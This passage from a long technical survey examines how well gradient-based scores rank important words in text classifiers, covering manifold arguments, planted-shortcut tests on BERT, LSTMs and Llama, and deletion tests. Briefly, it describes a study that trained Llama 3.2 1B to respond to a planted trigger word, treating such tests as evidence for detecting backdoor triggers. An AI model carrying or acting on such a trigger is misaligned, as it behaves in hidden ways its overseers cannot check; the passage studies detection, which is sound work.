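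The low dimension that Melamed and Caruana measured must therefore come from somewhere else, and padding is the obvious candidate. Reviews differ in length, so a common method, used in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, cuts longer ones to 500 tokens and fills shorter ones up to that length with a padding token. Because that token always has the same embedding, a position that held padding in every review would contribute no variance, and one that only the longest reviews reach would contribute very little.

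Dividing 6,000 dimensions by 64 gives about 94, so PCA would give the reported result if 94 positions held freely chosen words and the other 406 held only padding. Real reviews vary too much in length for the positions to split this exactly, but padding could account for a large part of the 26,000 unused dimensions.

If it does, the random gradients should also be at the padding positions, which have no words to rank. Melamed and Caruana ignore padding in their explanations and acknowledge that the text alone should have fewer off-manifold dimensions. Real words could still be affected at positions that few reviews reach. A network with separate weights for every position would barely train the weights for those positions, so a long review's gradients there could be mostly random.

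The number of reviews in the PCA also matters. N reviews can vary in at most N directions, so 6,000 components would explain all the variance in 6,000 reviews, whatever the reviews contained. Melamed and Caruana don't state how many reviews they used.

Dependence between positions could also leave dimensions unused, as in the previous section's example of data on a diagonal line, where each coordinate took every value but the two were always equal. Words constrain each other too, but much more loosely. If two texts differ in only one word, both lie in the data subspace, so their difference does too, and it is zero except at the changed word. A sentence such as "the film was ___" allows far more than 65 endings. If the embeddings of 65 of them are in general position, the 64 differences between the first and the others span every dimension of that position.

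If the subspace has to contain every possible text, exact dependence between positions can exclude almost nothing from it. Positions can still depend on each other approximately. For example, "of" is more likely than most words to follow "one". Such patterns lower the variance in some directions without removing it, and the theory gives no exact result for approximate dependence.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

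Text might also lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this idea on single tokens in four language models. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test is designed to reject, is that the embeddings around a given token lie on a smooth surface without sharp bends.

The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of the chosen token. On a two-dimensional sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by about four, and in a three-dimensional solid by about eight. On a graph with logarithms on both axes, the count therefore follows a straight line whose slope is the dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53. If the slope changes significantly as r grows, the dimension isn't constant, and the test rejects a manifold at that token.

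Robinson and colleagues also test a looser structure that they call a fiber bundle, in which the dimension may fall with distance. A cable, for example, is three-dimensional up close but looks like a line from far away. A slope that rises with distance rules out a fiber bundle too. They test for such a rise separately at small and large radii.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, small radius | Fiber bundle rejected, large radius |
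|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand. A few such tokens are enough to show that the whole set isn't a smooth surface. The other tokens aren't evidence of smoothness, because failing to reject the hypothesis is uninformative.

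The significance level was also one in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tokens tested, chance would produce about 50 rejections for GPT-2 and 32 for Mistral, not far from the actual counts. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they didn't, the smallest p-value for each model, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, would still be about 0.01 or less when multiplied by the vocabulary size. So there is good evidence that every model has some irregular tokens, but the exact counts are less certain.

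Many of the irregular tokens are fragments of words or can appear only at the beginning of a word. Some, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, which fits an earlier suggestion that words with several meanings lie where parts of the embedding space meet. The test can't distinguish a true break in the surface from a very sharp bend. It also depends on an estimate of how sharply the surface may bend, which Robinson and colleagues made by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

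The result applies to single tokens. For sequences, Robinson and colleagues argue that longer contexts can't permanently smooth out the irregularities. Their argument rests on a lemma that if X and the product of X and Y are both manifolds, then Y must be one too. It would follow that if the tokens don't form a manifold, sequences of a given length and sequences one token longer can't both form one. The lemma isn't true of every space. In 1959 the topologist R. H. Bing constructed a space that isn't a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such spaces are unusual, and the argument may well hold for token embeddings.

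Even so, it covers all possible sequences of tokens, including nonsense. The texts that people write are a tiny part of these, and the shape of that part could be either more or less regular.

The test also doesn't contradict the assumption behind the filter. Melamed and colleagues assume that the data lie in a flat subspace, but not that they fill it smoothly. A figure with a sharp corner can lie in a plane even though it isn't smooth. The irregular tokens are a bigger problem for methods that estimate a tangent space at each input, as the image studies did. For Melamed and Caruana, the more serious problem is that the words at a single position fill all its dimensions.

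### An LSTM has no frozen input weights

In the theorem's two-layer network, each hidden unit has a separate weight for each of the d input numbers. An LSTM instead applies the same input weights at every position, so each of its units has 64 weights for the current word rather than 32,000 for the whole review. Each training step changes these weights by a sum over positions, where each term is a multiple of the embedding of the word at that position. The embeddings of the words in the training reviews span all 64 dimensions, so training can move the weights away from their starting values in every direction.

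The random start may still affect the trained network, because training may move some weights only a little. But the theorem doesn't predict how much of the start remains in an LSTM, at which words, or how it affects the norm. Melamed and Caruana suggest studying how gradients behave in the architectures used for text as future research.

### Comparing gradients in different coordinates

The theorem also treats the inputs as fixed, but in many text classifiers, training changes the embeddings too. According to PyTorch's *Embedding* documentation, the library's standard embedding layer starts with random entries drawn from a normal distribution and learns them by default. Training moves a word's embedding along the gradient of the loss, including any off-manifold part. The data subspace therefore moves during training, possibly into the directions that were supposed to stay unused.

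Separately trained embedding tables create a more basic problem for the cosines, because two classifiers can behave identically and still have perpendicular gradients. Suppose one classifier has the gradient (0, 2) at "slow". Rotating all its embeddings and input weights by 90 degrees counterclockwise leaves every dot product between a weight vector and an embedding unchanged, so the new classifier gives exactly the same logit for every text. But its gradient at "slow" is (−2, 0), so the cosine between the two gradients is zero and the filter would treat the classifiers as disagreeing completely.

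Two tables that start from independent random numbers have no common orientation, so the fifth number in one is unrelated to the fifth number in the other. In 64 dimensions, the average absolute cosine would then be close to 0.10 for every word, and step 4 would rank the remaining words by noise. The problem disappears if all the classifiers use one fixed table, and it may be mild if they start from a common table and train it further.

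Melamed and Caruana write only that the surrogates have different initial weights. They don't state whether those weights include the embeddings, whether training changed the embeddings, or whether the classifiers shared an embedding table. Phrases as fitting as "poor story" would probably not have stood out if the cosines had been pure noise, which weakly suggests that the table was shared.

Comparing substitution estimates would avoid the problem. For each classifier, an analyst could use its gradient and embeddings to estimate the effect of replacing the word with each other word in the vocabulary. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change these estimates. The correlation between the two classifiers' estimates would show whether they agree about replacing the word, and it would exclude any part of the gradient that affects no real replacement.

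### What a rough tendency can justify

The best reply to these objections is that the filter can work even if the theorem doesn't hold exactly. Melamed and Caruana only try to separate gradients that are mostly off the manifold from those that are mostly on it, not to find the data subspace. They point out that this is easier than defending a classifier, because no attacker is trying to defeat the filter. If random gradients tend to be longer and less consistent than meaningful ones, the filter could improve many rankings without being right about every word.

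This reply works fairly well for the agreement score. If the classifiers share an embedding table, high cosines with several surrogates in 64 dimensions are very unlikely to arise by chance. They have to come from something the classifiers have in common, most likely the training data. This reasoning doesn't assume a flat subspace, and it applies to an LSTM as well as to a two-layer network.

However, agreement shows what the retrained copies have in common, and an analyst may want to know what one particular classifier did. Suppose the original PowerShell detector, because of its random start, relies on a harmless setup command that the retrained copies ignore. A faithful ranking for that detector should put the command near the top, but the filter would tend to remove it. Removing it may help a developer looking for patterns in the training data, but it would mislead a security team asking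 why the deployed detector raised an alarm.

The norm threshold is harder to defend because it assumes that a large gradient at a word is more often a sign of chance than of importance. In tests on BERT with planted shortcuts, norm ranking placed the shortcut tokens near the top, where the threshold would remove them. Related research on attacks also uses large gradients in the opposite way, to choose which words to check. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea that adversarial texts leave the data manifold. Its detector masks words one at a time, uses a language model to fill in each gap, and checks how often the classifier's decision changes. To save time, a second version masks only the words with large gradients, because attackers tend to concentrate on these. In experiments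 with three datasets, four classifiers and four types of attack, it detected attacks about as well as the full version or better.

This doesn't refute the filter, because finding tampered words is a different task from explaining a decision about an ordinary text. But the attacks replace real words or characters, and large gradients help to locate the changes. This suggests that these gradients at least partly reflect directions that a text can take.

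Melamed and Caruana don't report results for either half of their method alone. Ranking all the words by agreement, without a threshold, would require no further training. It would show whether the cosines are enough to find "poor story" and "impossible plot", and whether the surrogates disagree about the words with the largest gradients, as the theory predicts.

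## Tests in which the important words are known

Melamed and Caruana judged rankings by how apt the highlighted words looked. Other researchers use tests in which they know the important words before they compute any ranking. They either plant words that determine the label or choose a task in which grammar shows which word matters. They can then count how often a method ranks the right word first, without judging whether the highlights look sensible.

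### Where the answer comes from

Asking people to mark the important words in each text is the simplest way to get an answer key, but they may not mark the words the classifier uses. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier has probably learned to treat the name as a sign of electronics. One explanation method highlighted the name in a post by Joel Kolstad, but the human annotator had not marked it. A test based on the annotator's marks would count this highlight as an error, even though the classifier probably did rely on the name.

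A researcher can plant an important word by inserting an invented token into some texts at random and setting their labels to match it. Nothing else in those texts then reliably predicts the label. The researcher also has to check that the classifier relies on the token, because the data alone don't show what it learned.

The important word is less certain in tests based on grammar. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural, so a network that predicts a plural verb should have relied on "children" and not on "telescope". Software can find the subject, so large tests take little manual work. But other words can also show that the verb should be plural. In "few if any events in history are", "few" is a good clue, yet a ranking that puts it first counts as wrong because the subject is "events". Poerner and colleagues therefore trust their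 scores for comparing methods, but not as absolute measures of quality.

### Early tests on recurrent networks

To test topic and sentiment classifiers, Poerner and colleagues made hybrid documents by cutting Yelp reviews and posts from 20 newsgroups into sentences, shuffling them and joining them ten at a time. If a classifier labels such a document positive, the top-ranked word should come from a positive review. For verb agreement, they gave networks the part of a Wikipedia sentence before the verb and had them predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The top-ranked word should be the verb's subject.

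The five trained classifiers were an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), faster variants of both called QLSTM and QGRU, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short phrases. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the top-ranked word was correct.

| Test | Score | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hybrids | Gradient norm | 61 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
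| | Gradient times input | 88 | 85 | 81 | 77 | 86 |
| | Random word | 69 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| Newsgroup hybrids | Gradient norm | 45 | 47 | 25 | 33 | 79 |
| | Gradient times input | 79 | 76 | 59 | 72 | 89 |
| | Random word | 20 | 19 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Verb's subject | Gradient norm | 48 | 23 | 63 | 19 | – |
| | Gradient times input | 81 | 62 | 73 | 56 | – |
| | Random word | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | – |

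Gradient times input did better than the norm in all 14 comparisons. On the Yelp hybrids, the norm did no better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute its poor results to the missing sign. Suppose a classifier labels a hybrid review positive even though it contains "terrible", which came from a negative review. The classifier may be very sensitive to "terrible", and the norm may rank it first, but that counts as a miss in this test. The Yelp result therefore mostly confirms that the norm can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, which follows from its definition.

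The verb results are more worrying. On the QGRU and QLSTM, the norm ranked the subject first less often than a random choice would have, so these networks were usually most sensitive to some other word. On all four networks, it also did worse than always choosing the word just before the verb, which is the subject in about 66 per cent of cases. When a network predicted the wrong number, the top word should have been a noun with that number. The norm ranked such a noun first in 9 to 19 per cent of these cases, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for a random word and 34 to 46 per cent for gradient times input.

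In their 2019 tests of LSTMs, Arras and colleagues used arithmetic instead of language. An LSTM with a single hidden unit read 13 or 14 pairs of numbers. Two pairs had a number in the first slot, and the network had to add these two numbers and ignore the numbers in the second slot of the other pairs. Across 50 trained networks, the gradient-times-input scores at the two positions had an average correlation above 0.999 with the true numbers, and 99.7 per cent of the total score fell on those positions. When the network had to subtract the numbers, so that their order mattered, the share was 98 per cent.

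Arras and colleagues give no figures for the squared gradient norm in this task because it "performs poorly". The likely reason is that the positions tie, as words do in a classifier that sums its embeddings. A network can solve the addition task by summing the first slots of all the pairs, which gives every position the same gradient. The two correct positions would then together get two of 13 or 14 equal shares, about 15 per cent of the total.

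The squared norm did somewhat better on real sentences from film reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to three top-ranked words from each correctly classified sentence and measured how much accuracy fell. On their scale, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing the words that lower the class probability most when blanked out. The squared norm scored 35 and gradient times input scored 66. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-ranked words, hoping to remove evidence against the true class. Here the squared norm scored −18, worse than removing random words, and gradient times input scored 31.

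Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested larger networks, including a transformer, the same attention-based type of network as BERT. In a preliminary study, they found the norm "much worse" than gradient times input and left it out of their main experiments. By then, the results of tests with known answers were almost entirely unfavorable to the norm.

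### Planted shortcuts in BERT and an LSTM

The results for BERT in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* were very different. Its authors, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google, planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** the token "#0" or "#1" gives away the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives away the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes earlier gives away the label.

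The researchers planted each shortcut in three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences have about 20 tokens each; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of which are toxic. To make a planted text, they took a real one, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label by the shortcut's rule. The planted texts made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. This was meant to stop the classifier from treating every text with a strange token as a special case.

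Two checks showed that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On test sets in which every text contained the shortcut, the classifiers were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the rest of the text didn't indicate the label.

The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. It is the share of the top k ranked tokens that were planted, averaged over the test texts. A method that always ranks exactly one of two planted tokens in the top two scores 0.50. In the table, "mean" is the plain mean of a gradient's entries.

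| Dataset and shortcut | BERT: norm | BERT: gradient times input | BERT: mean | LSTM: norm | LSTM: gradient times input | LSTM: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
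| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

On BERT, the norm found almost every planted token, scoring at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings. The L1 and Euclidean norms gave the same results. The norm also beat LIME in seven settings, although LIME takes far more computation. The plain mean never scored above 0.45 on BERT. According to Bastings and colleagues, the mean's low scores explain why an earlier study that used it found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

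The LSTM results are closer to those of the earlier tests. The norm reliably found the single token in SST-2 and IMDB but scored only about 0.5 on every two-token shortcut. Gradient times input did better than the norm in seven settings, tied in one and did worse in one.

A second measure, the mean rank, is the average depth in the ranking at which the last planted token appears. For the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, the norm's mean rank was between 11 and 50, which suggests that it usually ranked one token high and the other much lower. The norm scored only 0.37 for the single token in the toxicity data, but the token's mean rank was 2, so on average it was still near the top. Gradient times input did worse than the norm only for the token in context in IMDB, where its mean rank was 212, against 22 for the norm.

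The two checks don't prove that the classifiers used both tokens of a pair. A classifier that used only "#0" or "#1", and not the context token, would also label every planted test text correctly. The ordinary training texts with a lone token discourage this, but Bastings and colleagues don't report how the classifiers did on such texts. A score near 0.5 for the LSTM could therefore be partly faithful. That seems unlikely for the ordered pairs, because gradient times input scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on them, which means it usually found both tokens.

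Each classifier was trained only once, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary with the random start. The planted tokens are also artificial. They occur nowhere else in the data, and the rule they follow has no exceptions.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm may work better on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and could make the gradients less noisy. They didn't test this.

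### BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

More recent tests raise doubts about that explanation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) returned to verb agreement in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, using about 29,000 samples from natural text. Each model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the researchers computed the gradient of the difference between the two logits. They tried the L1 norm and the squared Euclidean norm and reported whichever did better.

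The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted cases in which part of the subject was among the two top-ranked tokens. The table also includes AttnLRP, which starts with the output logit and works backward, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens. Like the gradient norm, AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | AttnLRP | Random scores |
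|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 77.5 | 29.2 | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| BERT large | 55.5 | 21.2 | 64.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 59.2 | 26.2 | 70.5 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 57.9 | 32.1 | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 | 36.5 | 88.4 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.5 | 37.7 | 88.5 | 24.1 |

On BERT base, the norm did as well as AttnLRP. This result, which comes from ordinary words and a different task, supports the finding from the planted shortcuts. On GPT-2, the norm did much better than gradient times input, which was close to chance. On Llama, the norm was close to chance and gradient times input did somewhat better.

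AttnLRP put the subject in the top two in 88 per cent of cases on Llama, so we can't explain the norm's failure there by saying that the model didn't use the subject. Llama also has residual connections, so they don't explain the pattern either. Arras and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why the model families differ so much, given how similar their components are.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) come close to a planted-token test of Llama in *XAI-Units*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word, and measured how much of each method's score fell on that word. For the version that responded most reliably, removing one token at a time scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. Integrated gradients was the only gradient method in the text test, so the result doesn't show how the gradient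 norm or gradient times input would have done.

The reliability of the trigger also made a large difference to the scores. No method scored above 0.08 on a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less consistently. A planted word seems to be easy to find only if training has made the model depend on it very heavily.

### Why the best score changes with the network

Different studies use different tasks, so a difference between their results could have many causes. The reversals within a single study are more informative. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM on the same datasets and shortcuts, and Arras and colleagues tested six transformers on a single task. In both studies, changing the network changed which score did better.

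These reversals are a problem for any general argument about which formula is right. Gradient times input has the advantage over the norm on the recurrent networks but fails badly on BERT. It should have the advantage on both in a test of which words a model used, because it estimates a word's contribution, while the norm measures sensitivity.

BERT's treatment of embeddings may be part of the reason, although none of these studies tests this. BERT adds each token's embedding to vectors that mark its position and text segment, then normalises the sum, which removes its overall scale. Doubling the sum would leave everything after this step practically unchanged, so if an analyst uses the sum as the input, gradient times input is practically zero for every token, whatever the token contributes. If the analyst uses only the token's own embedding, the score equals minus the dot product of the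 gradient with the position and segment vectors, which is an odd way to measure a word's contribution. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem. However, this normalisation can't explain why gradient times input also did badly on GPT-2, where an unnormalised copy of the embedding reaches the later layers.

The best method can also differ between networks of the same general type. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) made sentences that differ only in their gendered words and trained classifiers to tell the versions apart. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, but gradient times input did best on a small network with one attention layer. The scores also depended on how BERT was trained. For one sentence, gradient times input gave a high score to "she" in one fine-tuned version and to the name "Bella" in another.

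Ding and Koehn trained a three-layer quasi-recurrent network to imitate a four-layer one. On one verb-agreement test, integrated gradients ranked the nouns correctly in 80 per cent of cases for the four-layer network and 98 per cent for the three-layer one. They warn against generalising from one model configuration to another.

The better scoring method can vary by task, even for the same model. In a masking test on Llama 3.1 8B, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that a plain gradient score did slightly better than gradient times input on factual prompts but much worse on reading-comprehension questions.

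An analyst should therefore test a score on the network that needs explaining. Planting a shortcut in a copy of the training data and retraining the classifier takes fairly little effort and gives more relevant evidence than a published result for another architecture. The good results for BERT, for example, do little to support ranking words by gradient norm in Melamed and Caruana's film-review classifier, which is an LSTM. Their complaint that the norm highlights neutral words may well be justified for that network, even if their explanation is wrong.

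### From a planted token to the tone of a review

A numerical rating in a film review is about the closest thing in ordinary text to a planted shortcut. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, compared the two using gradient norms on BERT. They represented each text by its five top-ranked tokens and their scores, then grouped similar texts automatically. When they planted a two-token rule in SST-2, one group contained all 227 planted texts that BERT had assigned to the class under study and no other texts.

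They then took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 of which contained a rating such as "3/10". The best group consisted almost entirely of reviews with ratings, but included only half of the 245. Most of the remaining reviews with ratings had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Ebert and colleagues conclude that patterns in real data are subtler than planted ones. The norm may have missed ratings that BERT used, or BERT may have relied on other words in those reviews. The test can't decide between these explanations because nobody planted the ratings, so the correct answer isn't known.

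The tone of a review is even less like a planted token. A lukewarm review may contain no word as strong as "awful", only thirty or so mild words and phrases such as "almost", "adequate" and "at times". Each contributes a little, and several may matter only in combination with the words around them.

This makes the ranking much more vulnerable to chance, which mainly reorders words with similar norms. A planted token with a far larger norm than the rest will almost always come first, but the order of the mild words may change from one random start to the next. Precision at k doesn't measure this variation, because it depends only on whether the planted tokens are at the top, not on the order of the words below them.

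A planted token also differs from thirty mild words in that it is the only evidence for its label. The mild words largely provide the same evidence, and together they may saturate a unit inside the network, which would leave them all with small gradients.

The planted tests are therefore good evidence that the gradient norm can find shortcuts and backdoor triggers in BERT, but weak evidence that it can explain an ordinary prediction. None of these studies planted a signal that resembles tone, in which many words each weakly indicate the class. Researchers could test this by adding thirty invented tokens to the vocabulary, making each slightly more common in one class, and checking whether they rank above equally rare tokens that are unrelated to the label.

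## Tests that remove words and watch the prediction

Planted tokens and verb subjects give researchers a known correct answer to check a ranking against, but an ordinary review does not. For such texts, researchers mostly rely on deletion tests, in which they remove the top-ranked words, run the classifier again and record how much its prediction changes. These tests work with any classifier, text or ranking, but the changes are hard to interpret.

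### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two usual scores come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the researcher removes the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher keeps only those words and removes the rest. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, define them for a share K of the words and a set of m texts as

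Comp(K) = (1/m) Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top K)]

Suff(K) = (1/m) Σ [f(x) − f(the top K of x alone)],

where f is the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text x. A good ranking has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score.

In this invented example, a classifier gives "The plot is dull and predictable" a probability of 0.95 for "negative", and three rankings disagree about the top two words.

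| Top two words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, predictable | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| dull, plot | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| the, is | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The ranking topped by "dull" and "plot" finds one of the two words that matter, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.05 because "predictable" is still in the text and is enough to keep the prediction the same. Its sufficiency is almost perfect because "dull" is also enough. A ranking can therefore score well on sufficiency by luck. Of the 15 possible pairs of words in the sentence, 9 contain "dull" or "predictable". If all 9 keep the probability above 0.9, an analyst who picks two words at random gets an excellent score 60 per cent of the time.

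Many researchers average the results over several values of K, which shrinks the differences between methods because almost any ranking removes the important words once K reaches 90 per cent. Some record accuracy over a dataset instead of probability. Researchers can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a mask token or setting its embedding to zero.

### Results from 2017 to 2020

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) compared the squared gradient norm with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method AttnLRP builds on. The researchers took an LSTM trained on film reviews and deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 test sentences by setting the words' embeddings to zero. When they deleted the highest-ranked words first from correctly classified sentences, accuracy fell more with LRP's ranking than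 with the squared norm's. When they deleted the lowest-ranked words first from misclassified sentences, the squared norm did worse than random deletion, as it did again in their 2019 test.

Both results occur because the norm has no sign. Arras and colleagues pooled all the test sentences and listed the words with the largest squared norms for the class "very positive". The top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The lowest-ranked words were mostly stop words such as "of" and "that".

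Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained BERT, a CNN and an LSTM on three tasks, with five random starts for each combination. They then masked from 0 to 100 per cent of the words in steps of 10, starting with the top-ranked ones, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner, which indicates a better ranking.

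They reduced each gradient to one number using either the Euclidean norm or the mean, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.6 points. A mean of signed entries would probably have done much worse, so they may have averaged absolute values. They also tried multiplying each gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, before reducing it. The mean of these products is the dot product divided by the number of entries, so it ranks words exactly as gradient times input does, while the norm drops the sign.

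| Network and task | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Norm of the products | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 38.0 | 57.0 | 37.1 | 48.1 |
| BERT, film reviews | 49.1 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 59.0 |
| BERT, tweets | 39.3 | 55.5 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 34.2 | 47.1 | 31.6 | 56.2 |
| CNN, film reviews | 49.0 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| CNN, tweets | 35.7 | 64.5 | 35.9 | 65.8 |
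| LSTM, e-SNLI | 38.3 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 51.9 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 36.2 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| LSTM, tweets | 37.2 | 48.7 | 36.8 | 55.0 |

The gradient norm beat gradient times input in all nine rows. Random scores gave 56.1 for e-SNLI, 49.3 for film reviews and 56.5 for tweets, so the norm was clearly informative on short texts but no better than chance with BERT or the CNN on film reviews, which average 835 tokens. The LSTM's better score of 36.2 on film reviews may not mean the norm ranked words well, because Atanasova and colleagues print only one random score per dataset. Their LSTM classified the full reviews far less well than BERT did, so its curve starts lower however the words are ranked.

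They attribute the poor results for averaged products to smoothing over many values. But dividing by a constant doesn't change a ranking, so any harm must come from positive and negative products cancelling. The LSTM results also contradict the tests with known answers, in which gradient times input usually did best on recurrent networks. The mask may be part of the reason, because gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing a word's embedding with zeros, and a mask token usually has an embedding of its own.

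Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, replaced words instead of removing them. For each word, they sampled 100 substitutes that fit the context from BERT. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", replacing "forced" with "cold" left the probability of "negative" at about 1, but replacing it with "beautiful" cut that probability to 0.00014. A word's score is the original probability minus the average probability over its substitutes. A second score, the standard deviation over the substitutes, measures how much the prediction varies at that position.

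They computed these scores for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and correlated them with other methods' scores within each sentence. Their gradient score for each word is the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives (the L1 norm).

| Scores compared | MNLI (sentence pairs) | SST-2 (film reviews) | CoLA (grammaticality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and average fall | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
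| Gradient norm and average fall | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient norm and spread | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Deletion and average fall | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

On every task, the norm matched the spread better than it matched the average fall. This fits the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, since the spread doesn't depend on which word the writer chose. A correlation of about 0.3 is still weak. Harbecke and Alt take the low correlations as a sign that methods that ignore the discreteness of text may be unreliable, but they don't treat their own scores as a gold standard.

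### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which removes the lowest-ranked word, recomputes the scores and repeats for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They ranked words by gradient times input, which picked the same words for removal as trying each deletion in turn.

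The remaining words were mostly nonsense. One model classifies whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", it classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as a contradiction with 0.98 confidence. Input reduction cut the second sentence to "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction with 0.71 confidence. A question-answering model received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

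To find the shortest fragments, Feng and colleagues also considered several low-ranked words for removal at each step instead of always removing the lowest. The average fragment was 1.5 words long for sentence pairs and 2.3 for questions about paragraphs. People who saw the reduced questions scored 32 on a 100-point measure of answer quality, down from 81 with the full questions. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

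The ranking could still be right despite these results. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest score. Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still gave the right answer just as confidently, so the low score correctly reflected how little the model relied on the word. Feng and colleagues blame the model, which had never learned to be unsure about fragments. When they further trained the models to be uncertain about reduced texts, the average fragment for questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full texts.

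The fragments do expose a weakness in sufficiency. Keeping only "did" gives a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 for keeping the whole question, although the word reveals nothing about what the question asks. These fragments came from a search for such cases, so they show that this can happen but not how often an ordinary ranking benefits from it.

A word's importance can also change as other words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one more deletion. Most deletion tests compute the ranking once, on the full text, so the scores may be outdated by the time half the words are gone.

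### The damage itself

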